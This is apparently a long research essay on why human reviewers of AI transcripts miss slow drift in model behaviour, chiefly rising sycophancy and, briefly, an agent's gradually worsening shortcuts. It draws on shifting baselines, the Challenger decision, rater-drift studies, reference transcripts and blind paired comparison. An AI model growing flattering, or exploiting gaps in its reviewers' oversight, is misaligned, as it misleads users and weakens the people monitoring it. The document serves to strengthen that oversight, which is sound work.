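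Transcripts also vary far more than the couch did. In the earlier example, where average sycophancy rose from 0.78 to 0.98, the assumed variation implies that individual transcripts have a standard deviation of about 0.67. If scores are normally distributed, a random transcript from after the rise would be more sycophantic than a random one from before it only about 58% of the time. So even a reviewer who remembered one old transcript perfectly would learn little by comparing it with one new transcript.

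Reviewers also have little reason to compare transcripts with last month's, because their task is to look for problems in each one. Participants in the study by Simons and colleagues missed most of the gradual colour changes even though they were looking for a change, so asking reviewers to watch for drift may not be enough. They may need to see old and new transcripts side by side.

Serial dependence is the least convincing explanation for missing a change over weeks, because its known effects don't reach back far enough. Suppose sycophancy rises by 0.20 over 1,000 transcripts, or 0.0002 per transcript. A reviewer whose judgement shifted 13% toward the previous transcript, as the radiologists' did, would underestimate the current level by about 0.00003. Even a reviewer who repeated the average of the previous nine transcripts would be only five transcripts behind, an error of 0.001. The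 couch experiment was different because the pull reached back over a large part of the change. For drift over weeks to go unnoticed, the reviewer's idea of what is normal would also have to shift, which is a slower process.

Serial dependence could still affect individual verdicts. A reviewer who has just read several very flattering conversations might judge the next one more harshly or more leniently, depending on whether the earlier ones pull the judgment toward them or push it away. In a long transcript that gets worse turn by turn, the pull toward earlier turns could also make the decline harder to see, though nobody seems to have tested this.

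A team could measure how much the order of transcripts affects reviewers' scores by adapting a method from *The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment*. Some reviewers would score a set of transcripts twice in the same order, and others would score it twice in different orders. If earlier transcripts influence later scores, each reviewer's two sets of scores should differ more when the order changes.

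None of these studies shows whether reviewers would notice slow drift in text. To test this, researchers could give one group of reviewers real transcripts arranged so that average sycophancy rises over several weeks of reading, give another group the same transcripts in random order, and ask both groups at the end whether the system had changed.

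## How standards shift over weeks, years and changes of staff

A reviewer can also miss model drift because their idea of normal behaviour shifts with the model. Researchers call this a shifting baseline. Most of the evidence comes from studies of people who observe fish, birds and the weather. Nobody seems to have measured this effect in transcript reviewers.

### Fisheries scientists and the fish they started with

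In his 1995 essay *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries*, the fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly argued that fisheries scientists treat the fish stocks at the start of their own careers as the natural state and measure later losses from there. Stocks have fallen further by the time the next generation starts work, and its scientists take this lower level as their baseline. Each generation sees only its own part of the decline, so scientists set recovery targets too low.

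Pauly had no data on what scientists believed. He told a story about a colleague's grandfather, who in the 1920s was annoyed by the bluefin tuna that kept getting caught in his mackerel nets between Denmark and Sweden. Pauly complained that his field had no way of using such accounts. He repeated the complaint in Oceana's *Daniel Pauly and George Monbiot in conversation about "shifting baselines syndrome"*, saying that many fisheries scientists regard information about the past as anecdotal. A long-serving reviewer's impression that a chatbot used to flatter people less is the same kind of evidence. It is weak, but it may be the only evidence available if nobody kept the old transcripts.

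Researchers now use the term "shifting baseline syndrome" for two processes. In the one Pauly described, newcomers take what they find as normal because they never saw anything else. In the other, people who were there all along can forget the earlier state, or update their idea of normal without realising it.

Suppose the average sycophancy score from the earlier example rises by 0.02 a month, from 0.78 to 0.98 over ten months, and continues at that pace for another year. The table shows how large the rise would look to three imaginary reviewers.

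| What the reviewer treats as normal | Apparent rise after 10 months | Apparent rise after 22 months |
|---|---|---|
| The level when they joined, at the start | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| The level when they joined, in month 8 | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| The average of the last four months | 0.04 | 0.04 |

After ten months, the recent recruit, who compares behaviour with what they saw on joining, sees the same tiny rise as the reviewer who compares it with the average of the last four months. A year later, the recruit has a fair chance of noticing the change. The other reviewer will never notice it, however long they have worked there, because a steady rise of r a month always looks like a rise of r × m/2 when compared with the average of the last m months. Keeping or rotating experienced staff therefore affects a team's memory only to the extent that people hold on to their original baseline.

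### What would count as proof

Papworth and colleagues tried to test the idea in *Evidence for shifting baseline syndrome in conservation* (2009). They argued that researchers should first establish that the environment changed and that the changes people perceive are consistent with the biological record. Otherwise, an older person who remembers more birds might just be nostalgic. If both requirements are met and people's perceptions differ with age or experience, newcomers may be taking the present as normal. If people believe the past was like the present, they may have forgotten what they once saw.

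The researchers compared monitoring data on local birds with what residents of a Yorkshire village said about them, and found signs of both processes. This is useful evidence that baselines can shift, but it comes from one village and relies on what people remembered when asked. A record of what someone thought at the time would be much better evidence that their baseline had moved.

An AI company could collect such a record fairly cheaply. It would keep the old transcripts so that people could check how the model used to behave. In their first weeks, each new reviewer would write down how flattering they find a typical reply and which of a few sample replies they would accept. Some months later, they would answer the same questions again and try to recall their first answers.

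If reviewers remember their first answers as closer to the model's current behaviour than they really were, their memory has shifted. If they recall those answers correctly but now accept replies they once rejected, their tolerance has changed. If each reviewer has stayed consistent but recent recruits accept more than long-serving staff do, the likely cause is the newcomers' different starting point. This last comparison is the weakest of the three because people hired in different years can also differ in training and background.

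The model's behaviour would have to change during the study. If it didn't, reviewers might still become more lenient, but they couldn't be adjusting to a change in what the model normally does.

### How fast unusual weather stops seeming unusual

The best estimate of how fast standards shift comes from research on posts about the weather. *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception of climate change* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) used more than two billion Twitter posts from the United States. It compared how often people in each county posted about the weather with how unusual the local temperature was for the time of year. Unusual temperatures prompted more posts, but the effect faded when the same temperatures came back year after year. The researchers estimated that people judge the weather against roughly the past two to eight years,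 rather than a longer history.

They then applied this moving baseline to climate projections. Although temperatures rise a great deal over the century, the projected weather never looks very unusual compared with the few years before it. The last row of the table uses the same arithmetic.

Even after people stopped remarking on extreme temperatures, they kept expressing more negative feelings during them, so they still minded. A reviewer might likewise stop flagging a chatbot's flattery because every transcript contains some, but still find it irritating.

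The posts are an indirect measure, though, because people may stop mentioning a hot February once it is no longer news, even if they know that Februaries used to be colder. The estimate in years also doesn't transfer to transcripts. A given week of the year comes round once a year, whereas a reviewer might read hundreds of conversations in a month. A reviewer's baseline could move within weeks if it depends on the number of examples seen, or take years if it depends on elapsed time.

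### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

People who notice a change and record it can still come to accept it. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how this happened at NASA before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven.

Hot gas was not supposed to damage the rubber rings that sealed the joints in the shuttle's booster rockets. After a flight in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one of the rings. They investigated and concluded that the seal had enough margin to tolerate the erosion, and the flights continued. When damage recurred on later flights, they had a precedent for treating it as an acceptable risk. On the night before the last launch, engineers at the company that built the boosters warned that cold weather might stop the rings from sealing. Their managers overruled them.

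Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. In her account, people mostly followed the rules, and each decision looked reasonable given the one before. They ended up accepting something that would have alarmed an outsider, or them some years earlier. She rejected the popular view that managers had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to a schedule.

NASA's engineers had measured the erosion and discussed it in formal reviews, whereas most people didn't see the couch slowly change colour. A team monitoring an AI agent could similarly log an odd shortcut, decide that it caused no harm, and cite that decision when a slightly worse shortcut appears. Good records wouldn't prevent this, and the earlier entry might even make the next approval easier.

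A case study like Vaughan's can show how a group reached a decision in far more detail than an experiment could, but not how common the process is. Vaughan chose Challenger because it ended in disaster, and organisations accept small anomalies all the time without disaster, often correctly. One case also can't establish whether the engineers accepted the damage because it built up gradually. With the same analysis of the safety margin, they might have accepted it even if the worst of it had appeared on the first flight. To find out, researchers would need to follow many projects from the first anomaly onwards, including those that turned out well, and compare gradual problems with sudden ones of the same size.

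### The penny-jar experiments

For years, *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) offered experimental evidence that people fail to notice gradual wrongdoing, but its main claim no longer has good support.

The first experiment had 76 participants, most of them students. In each of 16 rounds, they looked at a photograph of a jar of pennies and approved or rejected an estimate of how much money was in it. To approve an estimate, they had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10% of the true value. The jar always held about $10. For half the participants, the estimates stayed at about $10 for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. For the other half, the estimates rose by 40 cents a round until they reached $14 in the eleventh round.

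Both groups therefore saw the same inflated estimates in the last six rounds. According to the paper, participants approved 52% of them after the gradual rise and 24% after the jump. In a second experiment, 74 people made their own estimates of the jar's contents in the last four rounds. These averaged $11.14 after the gradual rise and $10.23 after the jump. Gino and Bazerman took this as a sign that the gradual rise had shifted people's judgement as well as their willingness to approve.

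Participants earned 4% of every estimate they approved, but each approval had a one-in-ten chance of being checked, with a $5 fine if the estimate was too far out. Approving a $14 estimate that was too far out therefore earned 56 cents and cost an average of 50 cents in fines, so participants gained slightly by approving even an estimate that looked wrong. The researchers designed the payments to imitate auditors who depend on their clients' fees, but transcript reviewers don't usually earn more by passing a bad transcript.

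Gradual inflation doesn't explain why approvals in the gradual group rose from 26% in round 11 to 61% in round 12, when the estimate and the true value had barely changed.

#### The replication

In February 2025 Max Bazerman withdrew his support for the paper. He wrote on Many Co-Authors that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from it, which had not confirmed the original results. He also reported that Francesca Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four of the paper's studies, and that he had never had access to the raw data and didn't have the data needed to reproduce the published results.

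The website exists because of doubts about Gino's other work. Bazerman, Minson and colleagues explain in *About 'Many Co-Authors'* that Harvard placed Gino on leave in June 2023 after an 18-month investigation and asked for four articles to be retracted over concerns about data tampering. Gino denied wrongdoing and sued the university, which dismissed her in May 2025. The penny-jar paper was not one of the four, but its failed replication is reason enough to stop relying on it, whether or not its data were tampered with.

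Professional auditors don't seem to show the effect either. Rose, Rose and colleagues (2021), in *Why financial executives do bad things*, asked auditors to evaluate decisions by financial executives, some of which followed a series of smaller indiscretions. The auditors didn't react to the build-up, but they saw a higher risk of fraud when the chief financial officer set a negative tone by being unkind to staff and aggressive about earnings.

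Experiments on people's own dishonesty have produced conflicting results, and they don't test how well people monitor AI for gradual change. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes an experiment in which people cheated at double the rate when the opportunities grew gradually. But *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (2017) reports four experiments in which people were more likely to commit severe corruption when the chance came abruptly than when they had already taken part in minor corruption.

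#### What is left of the argument

A popular argument is that watchdogs tolerate gradual wrongdoing because each step is only a little worse than the one they just approved. The penny jar study was the direct experimental evidence for the claim about watchdogs. Without it, we have Vaughan's NASA case, where gradual change can't be separated from everything else that happened. We also have experiments on colours and an analysis of Twitter posts about the weather, but neither involves approving anyone's conduct.

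The null result in the penny-jar task doesn't establish that reviewers hold a steady standard. The task lasted 16 rounds and gave people an explicit limit of 10%, so it is weak evidence about several months of judging whether replies are too flattering. In another experiment, students called fewer dots blue once blue dots had become common, which suggests that standards can shift. But a team shouldn't assume that its reviewers will accept a bad transcript more readily because the model got there in small steps. Poor memory for how the model used to behave is a better-supported reason to expect them to miss the change.

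### Graders who rewrite their own criteria

People who grade AI output also change their standards, and much sooner than fisheries scientists do. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024), nine professionals who build products with language models checked a model's attempts to pick out the names of people, companies and other entities in tweets. They marked outputs good or bad, and a tool called EvalGen chose automated checks that agreed with their marks.

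Some participants stopped after ten outputs and others graded for up to ten minutes, which was long enough for their criteria to change. Five of the nine wanted to add a criterion after seeing a kind of bad output they hadn't anticipated. The same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them had required every entity to be a proper noun, but after seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns.

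The researchers named this "criteria drift". They describe it as a catch-22, because people need criteria to grade outputs but discover their criteria by grading. One participant, unsure whether a name taken from a hashtag should count, said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have led participants to fixed criteria, since they were adapting their criteria to the model's outputs. They compare this to a court refining its standards as new cases arrive.

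#### Before and after seeing the outputs

A later study, *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026), recorded people's criteria before they saw any output, which makes the change easier to examine. It recruited five dietitians, five maths teachers and ten people who had used such services. Participants read a request to an AI model, such as one for advice on losing weight, and wrote down what a good answer should contain. They then read three answers and revised or added to their lists.

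Some of the additions corrected mistakes. A dietitian who saw an answer recommending the paleo diet and carb cycling added that answers should include neither. Other additions seemed to copy what the answers did. After reading an answer that opened by saying whether a food was a good choice, a dietitian wrote that answers should do so right away. The dietitians wrote no criteria about whether an answer was easy to understand before reading the answers, but an average of 4.2 each afterwards.

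Szymanski and colleagues ask whether this is real criteria drift or something closer to overfitting, in which a standard fits the examples at hand too closely to be useful elsewhere. Their study can't show which it is. Participants spent about ten minutes on each request before seeing the answers and another 15 afterwards. Nobody spent the extra time just thinking, without the answers, so some of the new criteria might have occurred to them without seeing any.

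The researchers also had five AI models write criteria in the same two stages. After seeing the answers, the models mostly described features the answers already had and didn't add criteria for what was missing or wrong. The models were from 2024 and had minimal instructions, so current ones may well do better. But a team that asks an AI model to write a grading guide from this month's transcripts should check that the guide doesn't make this month's behaviour the standard.

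### Telling learning from drift

Whether a revised criterion is an improvement depends on the reason for the revision. The dietitian who ruled out carb cycling was learning, because the transcript brought to mind a professional objection that the dietitian would presumably have given a week earlier if asked. Drift is unwanted when a reviewer starts to accept mild flattery only because nearly every reply now contains some, which is no reason to think it less harmful. This can happen even if the written criteria stay the same.

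The change to the proper-noun rule is harder to classify. Requiring every entity to be a proper noun may have been unrealistic, in which case relaxing the rule was sensible. Or the two participants may have lowered the standard to one the model could meet. One way to find out would be to ask whether they would have made the same change after reading outputs from a better model.

Even a sensible revision to a standard can invalidate a trend. Suppose a model lists five entities for each tweet, and each entity has an independent 90% chance of being a proper noun.

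| Chance that each entity is a proper noun | Outputs that fail if all five must be | Outputs that fail if most must be |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 41% | 1% |
| 80% | 67% | 6% |

If the model gets worse while the team relaxes its rule, the recorded failure rate drops from 41% to 6%, and anyone who looked only at the chart would think the model had improved.

One of Shankar's participants twice marked an output as bad only to stay consistent with earlier marks, without believing it was bad. The researchers point out that this is good labelling practice but unhelpful to a tool designed to learn what the person wants. Staying consistent is right for someone measuring model drift. The same team may need fresh judgements to find problems it hadn't anticipated and consistent ones to compare this month with last month. It should keep the two apart by dating every change to the criteria, recording the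 reason, and regrading a sample of older transcripts under the new wording.

The two studies give conflicting advice about when to write the criteria. Szymanski and colleagues want experts to write them before seeing any output, much as teachers are advised to write a marking scheme before reading students' work. In the EvalGen study, people who had chosen criteria first regretted it, and one said everyone should have to look at 20 examples first. Neither study tested which order leads to more reliable grades.

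For monitoring drift, it seems best for experts to write down what they would object to before reading any transcripts, then read a varied set and revise the list, keeping both versions. The transcripts should come from several models or several months. If they all come from the current model, the experts will base their standard on the behaviour they are supposed to be judging.

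## Fixed reference transcripts and side-by-side comparison

When reviewers rescore the same transcripts months later, any consistent shift in their scores must come from a change in the reviewers. A team can measure this shift and subtract it from the trend in its scores for new transcripts.

### Measuring the reviewers with old transcripts

A reference transcript is an old transcript that a team keeps unchanged for this purpose. The procedure has four steps:

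1. At the start, several reviewers independently score a varied set of transcripts, and the team records the average score for each.
2. At regular intervals, the team mixes some of these transcripts into the current queue without marking them.
3. Reviewers score them like everything else.
4. The team works out how far the references' average score has moved and subtracts that from the change in the new transcripts.

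The starting scores should come from independent readings. If reviewers agree on a score through discussion, one reviewer's later score may differ from it even though nobody's standard has changed.

If N is the average score of new transcripts, R is the average score of the references, and 1 and 2 are the earlier and later periods, then

corrected change = (N₂ − N₁) − (R₂ − R₁)

Suppose reviewers score how concerning each transcript is, and a higher score is worse.

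| | Earlier average | Later average | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New transcripts | 2.0 | 2.2 | +0.2 |
| References | 3.0 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| New transcripts, corrected | | | +0.7 |

The raw scores (higher is worse) suggest that behaviour deteriorated slightly. But the reviewers now score the old transcripts half a point lower than they first did, so by their earlier standard behaviour got worse by 0.7 points.

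This assumes that the reviewers' standard shifted by the same amount on both sets. If they now give every transcript five-sixths of its old score, the references still fall from 3.0 to 2.5, but the true rise is 0.64, which is a small error. The error could be larger if reviewers had become lenient only about flattery, and flattery was common in the references but rare in the new transcripts. The true rise would then be close to 0.2. The references therefore need to resemble the new transcripts in the kinds and severity of problems they contain.

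### A new reviewer who hid an improvement

Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, analysed 2,611 recordings of job interviews that an AI agent conducted for the recruitment company micro1 between March and August 2026. One reviewer scored recordings throughout. A second joined in late May, scored roughly half of each batch from then on, and gave scores 0.79 standard deviations lower than the first reviewer's on the same batches. After adjusting for this difference, the researchers found that the agent's scores had risen by 0.53 standard deviations. The raw average had hardly moved because the second reviewer's lower scores offset the rise.

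Zhang and Esposito could make this adjustment because the two reviewers had worked on the same batches. But if both reviewers had become more lenient, their scores would have looked the same as if the agent had improved. Zhang and Esposito had to assume this hadn't happened. A set of reference recordings would have let them check.

The gap between the reviewers also depended on the kind of fault. It was 1.40 standard deviations for delays in the agent's replies, where reviewers had to decide how long was too long, but close to zero for whether the video froze. The reviewer who was stricter on the graded items was more lenient in flagging critical failures. Correcting every score by the same amount could make some scores less accurate, so a team should calculate a separate correction for each kind of fault.

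### Rating the same idea twice

Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, applied the correction to ratings of research ideas. They had 63 researchers at Duke University rate ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. In each round, each researcher rated six AI-generated ideas and one control idea from a published paper close to their own field. The control idea was the same both times, but the researchers didn't know that an idea would be repeated. They rated each idea on nine scales, which produced 7,938 ratings in total.

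The average score for the control idea rose by 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 10, which was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 1.01). Individual ratings were much less steady than the average, with a test-retest reliability of 0.586, where 1 would mean that everyone gave the same score both times.

Between the rounds, the researchers tuned an AI evaluator to match the first set of ratings and used it to choose the AI ideas for the second round. The second batch scored 0.29 points higher than the first, but 0.16 points lower once the researchers subtracted the change in each person's rating of the control idea.

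Zhang and colleagues' data don't establish their conclusion that the gain from tuning was only temporary. The corrected figure has a confidence interval from −0.77 to 0.45, which includes the original gain of 0.29. The 0.44 they subtracted could also be partly or wholly due to chance. The study does show that a team shouldn't announce a gain of 0.29 when its reviewers' standard may have moved by more than that.

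#### One control item per person

With 63 people, one repeated item each was enough to estimate the group's average shift to within about 0.56 points, but it gives very little information about any one person. The researchers calculate that an individual's score would have to change by about 4.4 points before anyone could be confident that the change exceeded the usual variation.

If ratings of transcripts were as noisy as these, one reviewer would need about 100 references to measure their own shift to within 0.44 points. Ten reviewers with ten references each could measure their average shift about as precisely, if their errors were independent.

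With a single control item, researchers also can't distinguish a general change in standards from a reaction to that item. Participants might have understood the control idea better on a second reading, or found this human-written idea more impressive by comparison after seeing a dozen AI ideas. Either reaction would raise the control's score without raising the AI ideas' scores, so the correction would subtract too much.

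Repeating several items reduces this problem. In a separate check, 24 people rated all seven ideas twice, and their scores rose by an average of 0.13 (interval −0.24 to 0.51). This estimate is more precise than the main study's, although it came from far fewer people. It provides no evidence that repeating the survey by itself raises scores, but it doesn't rule out a rise of 0.44.

### What exam markers do

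Markers of large exams use old papers to prevent drift and to measure it. They prevent it by working from anchor papers, which are examples with known scores. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) reproduces essay-marking instructions in which a committee of expert readers picks several real papers at various score points to cover a range of skill and different approaches to the task. Markers then rely heavily on these papers. A review team could do the same by keeping a few labelled transcripts beside the scoring guide, as long as it didn't also use them as hidden references.

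Exam programmes measure drift by having markers rescore old papers. NCIEA's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* describes the same basic correction as above. A new group of markers rescores a representative sample of old answers, and the difference between their average score and the original markers' average determines the adjustment.

#### Choosing references by their scores

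An unrepresentative sample can make scoring appear to drift when it hasn't. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025) illustrate this with an extreme case in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*. Each paper scores 1 or 2, and when it is rescored, it is equally likely to get either score, whatever it got the first time. If a team rescores 50 papers that first scored 1 and 50 that first scored 2, the average stays at 1.5. If it instead picks 10 that scored 1 and 90 that scored 2, the average falls from 1.9 to 1.5, and the markers seem to have become stricter.

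Real scores are more reliable than this, but the problem remains. Suppose the team in the worked example picked its references because they had looked bad, from a pool of transcripts averaging 2.0. Some would have scored high only because a reviewer was harsh that day. With the reliability found at Duke, references that first averaged 3.0 would average about 2.6 the next time, even if the reviewers' standards hadn't changed. Nearly all of the fall to 2.5 would come from how the team chose the references, and the corrected rise would be about 0.3 instead of 0.7.

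The team can avoid this by scoring the candidates twice at the start, choosing references by the first score and using the second as the baseline. Donoghue and Sgammato's similar method takes papers with the same first score and compares their new scores with the second scores markers gave them originally. In simulations with 50 to 1,000 papers, it falsely detected drift only about 2% of the time, regardless of how the papers were chosen. The usual paired test was reliable only when the chosen papers had the same mix of scores as the original set. Both methods were much worse at detecting modest drift with 50 papers than with several hundred.

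#### How large the drift is

Drift over several years can be small. *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (Measurement Incorporated, 2019) describes research by the testing company's staff, who used answers that experts had already scored to check marking across three annual rounds of a US school test. Marking of mathematics stayed fairly stable, and marking of short English answers became slightly stricter. For essays, markers became stricter on some traits and more lenient on others. The combined effect on students' scores was less than one point on scales 432 to 582 points wide. Opposite shifts may partly cancel in a total like this, which wouldn't happen in a team's chart of sycophancy alone.

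Larger shifts can occur within a single session. Yeates, Moult and colleagues (2022), in *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects*, studied a practical exam in which medical students moved between stations. Examiners scored videos of a few students between live performances. Some examiners saw a given video among their first eight performances and others saw it later. The videos averaged 19.9 points when seen early and 18.6 when seen late, on a scale from 6 to 27. The effect was fairly small (0.35 standard deviations), but almost a quarter of performances were close enough to the pass mark for it to change the result.

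The examiners' scores as a whole showed no reliable trend during the session. The fixed videos may have revealed a shift that differences between live students had hidden. Alternatively, the examiners may have judged the videos differently because they could see which performances were videos. Yeates and colleagues prefer the first explanation but treat the finding as tentative. They also describe two earlier studies of practical exams that disagreed about the direction of drift. Scores rose by 8.8% over ten stations in one study and fell by 3.27% between the first and last groups in the other. Neither study used fixed performances, so the students rather than the examiners could have changed.

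#### Differences between markers

Markers can shift in different directions. In *Developing Consistency Among Undergraduate Graders Scoring Open-Ended Statistics Tasks* (2024), one student grader went from giving the lowest average score to the highest after a week of training on the scoring guide, while another went from the highest to the lowest. *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items* (Hoskens and Wilson, 2001) found that essay markers drifted towards the average over five marking periods, while their team leaders received feedback on how strict the markers were.

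Shifts like these can leave the group's average unchanged even when individual reviewers' standards change a lot. If a reviewer whose standards have shifted then takes on a larger share of the queue, a correction based on the group's average will be wrong. Statistical models can estimate each marker's strictness separately. The *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) also lets strictness vary as marking proceeds and depend on the quality of the previous student's work. A team that records who read each transcript, and in what order, could use such a model to distinguish the brief effect of the previous transcript from a lasting change in standards.

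Subtracting a shift also can't repair a loss of discrimination. If the references range from 1 to 5 and average 3, a reviewer who stopped reading and gave every transcript a 3 would get the average exactly right. *Rater Drift in Constructed Response Scoring via Latent Class Signal Detection Theory* (Park, 2011) found that changes in markers' strictness had little effect on how students were classified, whereas a loss of discrimination mattered more. A team should check both whether the average has moved and whether reviewers still give the worst references the worst scores.

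### Judging old and new answers together

A team can keep reviewer drift out of a comparison by having people judge old and new material at the same time. In *Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026), teachers scored students' first and final drafts in random order without knowing which was which, and the same teacher scored both of a student's drafts. A teacher who was unusually strict that week would have been equally strict with both drafts.

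The team saves users' requests along with the old answers, then sends the same requests to the current model. Reviewers see each pair of answers in random order, without being told which is older, and say which one is more flattering. They don't have to remember how the model used to behave or score each answer's flattery on a scale.

Using the same request for both answers also removes much of the variation between transcripts. In the earlier example of rising sycophancy, a random later transcript was more sycophantic than an earlier one 58% of the time. If half of the variation in scores comes from the request, the later of two answers to the same request would be more sycophantic about 62% of the time. Reviewers would then need about 140 pairs, instead of 280, for an 80% chance of detecting the change.

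#### Fifty years of maths exams

Jones, Wheadon and colleagues, in *Fifty years of A-level mathematics*, used paired comparisons to test whether standards had fallen in A-level maths, an exam that many school leavers in England take before university. They obtained 66 exam scripts from 1964, 1968, 1996 and 2012 and split them into 546 answers. Twenty doctoral students in mathematics made 5,000 judgements in total, each time saying which of two exam candidates was the better mathematician.

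To hide the age of the answers, the researchers retyped every question and had one person rewrite every answer by hand. They chose judges from various countries, most of whom didn't know the exam, and didn't tell them the purpose of the study. In an earlier study of A-levels, the judges had worked out that they were comparing standards over time, which could have biased anyone who already believed that old exams were harder. This time, a questionnaire afterwards showed that none of the judges had guessed.

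The judges rated work from the 1960s above recent work with the same grade, but the researchers found no evidence of a decline since the 1990s. Linford's *a level maths standards not as good as the 1960s* reports that a recent B was equivalent to an E in the 1960s. Hiding the age of the material seems to have been worthwhile, because *Comparing examination standards without graded candidate scripts* (Jones, Foster and Hunter, 2022) later found that old and new exam papers had to be put into the same format to compare them properly.

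#### What pairs hide

The A-level pairs often contain answers to different questions, and judges don't fully allow for how hard a question is. In *Does comparative judgement of scripts provide an effective means of maintaining standards*, Benton, Leech and Hughes (2020) measured this by splitting one maths exam into two halves. The 16,345 students who took it scored about five marks lower on the second half. Six experienced markers compared 300 pairs of half-papers by different students, and their choices implied a difference of only 3.4 marks. If users start asking an AI system harder questions, reviewers who compare its old and new answers will probably allow for some of the added difficulty, but not all of it.

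Pairing answers to the same request avoids that problem, but it tests the model only on old requests, so it can't reveal faults that appear only in new kinds of conversation. Long conversations are also hard to pair, because the user's second message responds to the model's first answer. If the current model answers differently, the rest of the saved conversation may no longer make sense.

Side-by-side comparison doesn't show whether either answer is acceptable. Reviewers might prefer the new answer 70% of the time even when both answers give dangerous advice. A team that needs to know how many answers are unacceptable still needs people to score each one individually.

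Comparing answers in pairs also doesn't correct for every change in the reviewers. A reviewer who has become more lenient will be equally lenient with both answers, so the leniency cancels out. But a reviewer may also have come to like the current model's style, and that preference will favour the new answer every time. The Duke researchers found no significant change in how much weight people gave to qualities such as originality and clarity, which is mildly reassuring. But their study covered only a few weeks, and nobody in it was reading one model's output every day.

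### Recognised and outdated references

Hidden references work only if reviewers treat them like any other transcript. A reviewer who recognises one may repeat their earlier score, which hides the change the team is trying to measure. If reviewers in the worked example recognised half of the references and repeated their earlier scores for those, the references' average would fall only to 2.75, and the corrected rise would be 0.45 instead of 0.7.

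A large pool lets the team avoid showing a reviewer the same transcript often. The team should also remove dates, version names and mentions of old news. It can't rewrite the transcripts as much as Jones and Wheadon's team rewrote the exam answers, because a chatbot's phrasing is part of what reviewers judge. A reviewer might therefore still recognise an older model by an expression it often uses. The team could occasionally ask reviewers which transcripts they think are old, and check whether they do better than chance.

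References also go out of date. Advice that was sound when the team saved it may since have been shown to be wrong, and a reviewer would then be right to mark it down. Scoring guides change as well. Jones and colleagues describe an attempt to compare maths scripts from 1963 and 1973 in which examiners marked both sets by the 1973 criteria. The syllabus had changed in between, so students from 1963 got no credit for work that didn't fit the newer criteria.

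Old reference transcripts also can't show how reviewers judge a fault that first appeared after the team chose them. The scoring scheme may miss such a fault too. While micro1 was testing changes to its interviewing agent, reviewers' overall impression of the test version fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10, but scores on the nine-part checklist barely changed. Zhang and Esposito conclude that the checklist didn't cover what the reviewers had noticed, and recommend keeping a question about overall impression.

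A team therefore has to replace some references from time to time. If it replaces them all at once, it loses the link to the earlier standard. It should introduce new ones while the old ones are still in use, so that reviewers score both sets in the same period. Each handover adds some error. If these errors are independent and about 0.1 points each, four handovers add about 0.2 points, as much as the whole raw rise in the worked example.

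### When users ask for different things

Even perfect reference transcripts correct only for changes in how reviewers score. The corrected rise of 0.7 still combines any change in the model with any change in what users ask.

Suppose conversations about conspiracies average 4.0 on the concern scale, all others average 1.5, and neither average changes. If conspiracies make up 20% of the queue, the overall average is 2.0. If their share grows to 48%, the overall average is 2.7. The corrected rise would be 0.7, even though the model's behaviour has not changed.

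Such shifts happen in practice. Between March and May 2026, interviews for software jobs rose from 17% to 27% of micro1's total. The share of applicants who came through referrals fell from 79% for jobs posted in April to 44% for those posted in August. The recordings didn't identify the job or the candidate, so the researchers couldn't tell how much these changes had affected the scores. They thought the improvement was mostly real, partly because it was concentrated in faults that engineers had worked on.

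A team that records the topic of each transcript can calculate the average for each topic and combine the averages in fixed proportions. In the example, keeping conspiracies at 20% would bring the later average back to 2.0. This corrects only for differences the team has recorded. It would not correct for changes within a topic, such as users starting to bring up conspiracies in greater distress.

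Blind pairs provide a separate check because both answers in a pair respond to the same request. If the corrected score has risen but reviewers see no difference between the old and new answers, the more likely explanation is that users are asking for different things. The model could still have become worse at handling the newer requests. To test that, the team could send a sample of those requests to the old version of the model, if it is still available, and compare its answers with the current ones.

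## Rotating reviewers, breaks and second readers

Reference transcripts and blind pairs can reveal that reviewers' standards have changed. A common suggestion for preventing missed problems is to rotate reviewers, but "rotation" can refer to at least four measures, which address different failures.

| Measure | What it could fix | What it leaves unfixed |
|---|---|---|
| Short breaks | Lapses and a stricter criterion late in a session | A standard that has shifted over months |
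| Switching tasks within a day | Boredom, or too much reliance on an AI grader | A standard that has shifted over months |
| Replacing reviewers after months | Habituation to the system's faults | Newcomers' ignorance of how the system used to behave |
| An independent second reader | Problems that one person happens to miss | Problems that both readers regard as normal |

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people who oversee AI agents take enforced breaks, switch tasks, work in shifts and have a second person review consequential actions. The best tests of such measures come from hospitals, airports and factory inspections.

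### Two readers in opposite orders

In English breast screening, two readers examine each woman's mammograms, and they normally work through a batch in the same order. If both became less watchful towards the end, they would tend to miss cancers in the same women. Reversing the order for one of them should prevent this, because each reader would start with the mammograms the other read last.

Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues tested this in a year-long trial, reported in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (2016). The trial, also the source of the earlier figures on English readers' sessions and breaks, covered 46 screening centres and 1,194,147 women. Software randomly assigned each of about 37,700 batches, typically of 35 women, to be read by both readers in the same order or in opposite orders. In some same-order batches both readers worked backwards,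 so a reader working backwards couldn't tell which group the batch was in.

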